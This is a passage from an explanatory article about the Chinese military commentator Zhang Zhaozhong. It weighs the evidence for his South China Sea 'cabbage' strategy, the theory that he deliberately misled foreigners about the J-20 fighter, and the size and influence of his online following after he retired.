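Another item on the *Global Times* website the same day makes it harder to treat Zhang as the PLA's spokesman. According to Chinascope's *Soft Power Can No Longer Solve the South China Sea Dispute*, Han Xudong, also a professor at the National Defense University, asked why China couldn't make military moves at Scarborough and Second Thomas shoals immediately, whereas Zhang had called fighting the last resort. Editors may well have planned for two professors from the same university to discuss the same shoals, but the two gave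 different advice, so they can't both have been announcing the PLA's policy.

Later events don't support the idea that Zhang had announced a plan for Second Thomas either. China did not repeat its Scarborough approach there, according to *Between assertiveness and self-restraint*, a scholarly article on China's policy in the South China Sea. It tried something closer to Zhang's proposal in March 2014, when its coast guard turned back two supply boats. The Philippines then dropped supplies from the air, and another boat got through later that month. Takshashila's *The Sea Heats Up* (2026) reports that a Chinese coast guard vessel and two Philippine Navy dinghies collided at the shoal in July 2026, so the Philippines was still contesting it 13 years after Zhang estimated that the marines could last a week or two without supplies. China never kept up a complete blockade, however, so his estimate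 remains largely untested.

Analysts continued to use Zhang's metaphor. One named Gill urged Manila to consider Beijing's "cabbage tactics" when planning how to deter China, according to the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld (2023). American official writing has favoured the term "salami-slicing". The May 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Strategic Competition in South and East China Seas*, excerpted in Erickson (2025), notes that observers often use this term for China's approach. Salami-slicing means making a series of small gains over time, each too small to justify a war, whereas Zhang's cabbage describes how ships surround one place.

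China's layers of ships at Scarborough have grown thicker. The WPS Dispatch, a quarterly report on the dispute, describes a "layered patrol strategy" there in 2026, with six to eight Chinese militia boats staying inside the lagoon from March. AMTI's *Occupational Risk*, a study of ship-tracking data by a Washington research group, counted 933 ship-days of Chinese coast guard presence in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,099 in all of 2025. That is an average of about five ships a day, up from three. Zhang described this pattern early and fairly accurately, which is to his credit as an analyst, but it doesn't show that he helped design it.

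### The J-20 and the theory of deliberate deception

Some of Zhang's admirers think he said foolish things on purpose, to make foreigners underestimate China. Their best-known example is the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. *Zhang Zhaozhong*, a 2026 copy of his Wikipedia article, says he denied the J-20's existence by exaggerating America's technological lead, and called the prototype a "modified J-10", after an older Chinese fighter. The article counts this among remarks he made to hide China's real strength.

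The remark made China look weaker, which would have suited a deception, but it could hardly have kept the aircraft secret. Foreign intelligence agencies had much better evidence than a television guest's opinion. In November 2009 a deputy commander of the Chinese air force, He Weirong, said on CCTV that a new-generation fighter would soon fly. Photographs of the prototype were circulating by the end of 2010, and it made its first test flight in January 2011, while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was visiting Beijing.

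Americans did underestimate China's progress. Gates had said in July 2009 that China would probably have no such aircraft by 2020, and the J-20 entered service in 2017. But nothing suggests that Zhang caused this mistake. He may have shared it, as he had long believed that China was far behind the United States in technology. The quotation also needs to be confirmed with a dated recording, because Chubb warned that people had probably invented many of the remarks attributed to Zhang.

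A larger problem for the theory is that Zhang often made China sound stronger than it was, as in his remarks about the fishing boats and the rabbit. Believers can say that he hid China's strength when he understated it and frightened its enemies when he exaggerated it, but then almost anything he said would confirm the theory.

Wang Hongguang, the general who had complained about military pundits in 2013, defended Zhang in August 2014. Wang had been deputy commander of the Nanjing Military Region, so he knew more about operations than most of Zhang's critics. According to Miles Yu's hostile column in The Washington Times (2014), Wang called the internet users who mocked Zhang slaves to foreigners and questioned whether they were still Chinese. He insisted that seaweed could entangle a submarine's propellers and that dirty air could weaken laser guidance, and called these statements "truths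 proven by facts".

So Wang defended the remarks as true and did not say that Zhang had been fooling anyone. A general who knew about a deception might have said the same thing to protect it, but that possibility is not evidence of one. Wang also boasted that some Chinese military capabilities had reached the world's leading level ten years earlier, which would be odd to write in a national newspaper if the aim was to make China look weak. His defence shows that Zhang had at least one senior admirer outside the propaganda system. It also suggests that Wang's 2013 complaint was not aimed at every military commentator.

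To show that Zhang meant to deceive, someone would need a record from the time, such as a propaganda instruction telling him to deny the J-20, or proof that he had seen the aircraft's test data before he spoke. A statement by Zhang years later that he had been pretending would be much weaker evidence, since it would turn his mistakes into successes. A fair sample of his broadcasts could also help. If he was usually accurate about foreign weapons but consistently made secret Chinese ones seem worse than they were, deception would become a serious possibility. Showing that the deception worked would also require evidence that a foreign government had believed him.

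## Online audience after retirement

In August 2014 Wang Hongguang defended Zhang by insulting the people who laughed at him. A year later Zhang began joining in the jokes about himself, which was a much more effective response. By the spring of 2016 he had two online shows, a fast-growing account on the messaging app WeChat, and fans who queued for selfies with him.

### The dressing-room clip

A month after Zhang retired from the PLA in July 2015, the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV approached him for an interview about his military views and his many slips on air. A candid dressing-room video of him deftly powdering his own face before the interview spread widely online. According to Sixth Tone, people made fun of him at first and then began to compliment his clothes. They also noticed that his powder compact was Armani.

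Bi Feng, an editor of the Phoenix programme, thought young people liked Zhang because he treated them as friends and didn't talk down to them. Zhang's own explanation was that "pretentiousness kills conversation." Bi gave the example of video games, which Zhang recommended as a way to learn about military matters. Many young Chinese had grown up hearing from parents and teachers that games were a waste of time, so a rear admiral's approval probably mattered to them.

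He also began to call himself "the chief", the nickname internet users had invented to mock him. This was a change from 2014, when he complained that people took his smog remark out of context. Retirement probably made the change easier, because a serving officer who joked about his own bad forecasts might have embarrassed the PLA.

Some of the earlier mockery had used Zhang to make fun of official optimism in general. China Digital Times describes a Weibo account called GeneralZhangZhaozhong, unverified and probably a joke, which posted a snarky forecast of China's political future. The user who had shared the screenshot of Zhang calling the political situation stable later deleted it and several other posts, possibly after warnings from Sina, which runs Weibo. Zhang was a good target for such jokes while he spoke on CCTV in uniform, but less so after he retired and started making them himself.

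The change was most visible on Bilibili, a video site with a young audience where viewers' comments scroll across the picture. Its users had once ridiculed Zhang but now filled the screen with greetings such as "Salute the chief!" Sixth Tone attributes the friendlier comments to most of the site's 50 million users, which can't be true, because only people watching a video of Zhang would have had reason to comment on it. The greeting is also easy to copy, and some viewers surely meant it as a joke. It is unclear how many of his old critics changed their minds, since the friendlier comments could have come from new viewers who had never seen his broadcasts about Iraq or Libya.

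By 2020 even the nickname had a kinder explanation. The World of Chinese's *Old Fashioned* (2020), a November article about elderly internet celebrities, traces it to Zhang's habit of playing down China's military strength and then being contradicted by news of the latest Chinese weapons. Earlier evidence suggests that the nickname came from his wrong forecasts. The magazine's explanation resembles his admirers' theory that he fooled foreigners on purpose. That an ordinary magazine printed it suggests the theory had spread well beyond his fans, but the article adds no evidence for the theory.

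### The Chief Zhaozhong accounts

Zhang's first two online shows, an audio series on aircraft carriers and a video series on Japan's wars against other countries, began in the autumn of 2015. Both subjects were timely. China had only one carrier, the *Liaoning*, and the defence ministry confirmed on 31 December that China was building a second. Beijing had also held a large military parade in September for the seventieth anniversary of Japan's surrender.

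The makers of JunWu ("military and weaponry"), a popular online series about military affairs and gaming, produced the videos. Zhang said, "I cooperate with them because they have sway over young people."

At the end of 2015, Zhang also started a WeChat public account, which sends articles to subscribers much like a newsletter. In early 2016 he posted a notice there seeking more people for his team. This account and others on other platforms used the name 局座召忠 ("Chief Zhaozhong"), which made the old insult part of his brand.

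| Outlet | Start | Content | Audience figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio series | Autumn 2015 | Aircraft carriers | About 95 million plays by spring 2016 | Zhang's assistant, Zhao Na |
| Video series | Autumn 2015 | Japan's wars | Over 70 million plays by spring 2016 | Zhao Na |
| WeChat | End of 2015 | Articles and notices | Over 370,000 subscribers in late March 2016 | Sixth Tone |
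| Weibo | 2016 | Uncertain | 880,000 followers on the first day | Unofficial biographical summaries |
| Bilibili | By spring 2016 | Talks on life and history, later commentary on world politics and military affairs | Over 4 million followers in November 2020 | The World of Chinese |

The weakest figure is the 880,000 Weibo followers Zhang is said to have gained in a day. His WeChat account took about three months to reach 370,000 subscribers, or roughly 4,000 a day, so the Weibo account would have grown more than 200 times as fast. This is possible because following someone on Weibo takes a single tap and the site can recommend a new celebrity to millions of users. Weibo also had a well-known problem with fake followers. The claim needs a dated screenshot or a news report from the time. Sixth Tone's profile from early April 2016 doesn't mention a Weibo account, so if the year is right, Zhang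 probably opened it after that.

Anyone quoting Zhang from Weibo also needs to check which account posted the words. The joke account used his name years before his own reportedly launched, and a sarcastic post from it could easily be mistaken for another of his blunders.

### Plays, subscribers and followers

The 95 million plays of the aircraft carrier series don't show how many people listened to it. Audio and video sites generally count a play whenever someone starts an episode, so a person who hears 50 episodes adds 50 plays. If the series had 50 episodes and every listener heard all of them, 1.9 million listeners would account for the total. If most people tried one or two episodes and gave up, the audience was much larger, but most of them heard much less of the series.

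As Zhang's assistant, Zhao Na was in a good position to know the numbers but also had a reason to present them favorably. Play counts on Chinese sites were unreliable because companies sold fake views. In September 2018 iQiyi, one of the country's largest video sites, stopped displaying play counts, partly to discourage the practice. Zhang's totals may be genuine, but nobody outside the sites could have checked them.

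The number of subscribers is closer to a count of people, since most people have only one or two WeChat accounts, but many subscribers never open what they receive. The number of times people open an article would be a better measure, but WeChat's public counter stops at "100,000+", so an outsider couldn't tell an article with 110,000 readings from one with a million.

Zhang's 4 million followers on Bilibili are the best sign that his popularity lasted, because the figure comes from 2020, five years after the dressing-room clip. Bilibili had nearly 200 million monthly users by then, so about one in 50 may have followed him. However, people who lose interest often don't unfollow, so the figure doesn't show how many were still watching.

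Some of them may have enjoyed seeing an older man so at home on a young people's website. The World of Chinese describes a 79-year-old woman, known as "Grandma Wang Who Only Wears High Heels", who attracted more than 16 million followers on the short-video app Douyin with make-up, clothes and advice about life. Zhao Haiguo, who runs a similar account, told *China Newsweek* that elderly celebrities win people's trust more easily because of their age. Zhao's business was hiring pensioners to promote products, so the claim is partly advertising. It also does not fit Zhang well, since he became famous for being wrong. But Grandma Wang's success shows that a retired person could attract a huge young following without any military or political message.

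### Young people who don't watch the news

Zhang told Sixth Tone that he wanted young people to feel more patriotism and love for the army. "Youth are the draft pool for the military," he said, but few of them read the *People's Daily* or followed the news on CCTV. He saw the problem as how to reach them and "convince them of their duty to the nation".

Chinese law provides for conscription, but in practice the PLA takes mostly volunteers, so it depends on young people wanting to join. Chubb had argued in 2013 that the hawks' publicity work also reached Chinese audiences. Zhang was now trying to reach the part of that audience that had stopped watching official news, and he was unusually open about this aim.

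He prepared by studying his audience. His phone held many of the apps and websites young people used, including Zhihu, where users answer each other's questions, and "Serious Gossip", a popular WeChat account. He reasoned that he couldn't influence young people until he knew what interested them.

Sixth Tone's reporters doubted that it was working. On 6 March 2016 they watched Zhang record an episode of the television talent show *The Brain* in Nanjing. Young women cheered as he left the stage, and Wang Sikai, 22, said she had always wanted to marry someone like him. Xue Xiaofei, 25, who was waiting for a selfie, called him tall and handsome but had nothing to say when the reporters asked about his military views.

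This is amusing but weak evidence of his online influence. The reporters met these women at a talent show recording, whereas the audience for his military programmes was mostly young men. Someone can also admire a television guest without having heard any of his lectures. Asking the same question of people who had finished the series on aircraft carriers would have been a better test.

Bilibili users responded warmly when Zhang talked about life, but they lost interest when he turned to military history. He once asked his fans what they wanted to know about Toyotomi Hideyoshi, and nobody answered. Hideyoshi was an obvious subject for someone explaining Japan's wars, because the Japanese warlord had invaded Korea in 1592 and fought the Chinese army that came to its aid. The silence suggests that viewers had come for Zhang himself and that he couldn't count on them to take an interest in history,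 though they may just have known too little about Hideyoshi to ask anything.

Zhang had chosen JunWu for its influence over young people, but the site's head, Zeng Hang, doubted that this influence extended to politics. He said that many of its fans, mostly men between 18 and 30, preferred to get their military knowledge from online games and didn't like to connect it with politics. "They like a tank in the same way they like football," he said. "They think it's cool, and that's all." His doubts deserve some weight because his company produced the show and he had every reason to promote it.

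Gai Qi, a cultural studies researcher at Capital Normal University in Beijing, offered a different explanation. She thought Zhang's grandfatherly manner suited young internet users whose political concerns were "huge but hollow", and who paid little attention to matters closer to their own lives, such as gender equality, traffic and smog. She can't be entirely right about smog, because internet users had mocked Zhang over it two years earlier. Zeng described fans who wanted to hear about military hardware without politics, whereas the people Gai described already cared about the grand national causes that Zhang promoted. Zhang may have had little to teach them, but he could have strengthened the feelings they already had.

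That effect would be difficult to separate from the influence of everything else young people saw on the same site. *China's viral villages*, an article about nationalism on Bilibili during the COVID-19 epidemic, describes a music video in which young singers, influencers and animated online personalities took turns singing encouraging lines. Almost 40 actors, athletes, pop stars and other entertainers, aged from 20 to 80, then addressed viewers between scenes of the outbreak in Wuhan. By then, far more fashionable people were offering the patriotic mixture of entertainment and public duty that Zhang had been trying out in 2015, so a Bilibili user could have become more patriotic between 2016 and 2020 without ever watching him.

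Nobody appears to have measured whether Zhang's videos change young people's views of the army or their interest in enlisting. A researcher could test this by showing some of the videos to a random half of a group of students and comparing the two halves a few months later. Comparing his followers with other young people would be much less useful, since people who already like the military are more likely to follow a retired rear admiral.

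The reports of weak influence also come from the first months of his online career. By late 2020 his Bilibili videos covered international politics and military affairs, in a style The World of Chinese describes as professional and witty. He would have struggled to build a following of 4 million with this material if people had wanted only his charm and his thoughts on life. He probably got many young people to listen to military commentary, which was one of his aims. It is unknown whether they felt any greater duty to the nation afterwards.

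### Since 2020

According to unofficial biographical summaries, Zhang retired from public appearances in 2020 and has kept a low profile since. They don't give the month, his last programme or any statement by him. In November 2020, The World of Chinese still wrote in the present tense that he posted videos of himself. If both are right, he stopped in the last weeks of the year. But his account may already have been inactive when the article was written. The article covers several celebrities, doesn't quote Zhang and misspells his name as "Shaozhong", so its writer may not have checked carefully when he last posted.

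New posts under the name Chief Zhaozhong would not show whether Zhang himself is still active. He had been hiring staff since 2016, and JunWu had made videos for him before that. His team could keep writing articles and cutting old footage into new clips long after he stopped recording, and other users could repost the clips with new dates. Better evidence would be a video in which he discusses recent news, or a report by someone who saw him at an event.

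A dated recording of Zhang discussing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, would show that he hadn't left public life in 2020 or had since returned. CCTV once invited him to explain wars of this kind as they happened, and he would have found this one hard to ignore if he had still been working as a commentator. Without such a recording, a withdrawal around the end of 2020, when he was 68, remains plausible but poorly documented. He may have stopped because of his age, because he had had enough, or because the authorities wanted him to, but there is no good evidence for choosing among these reasons.
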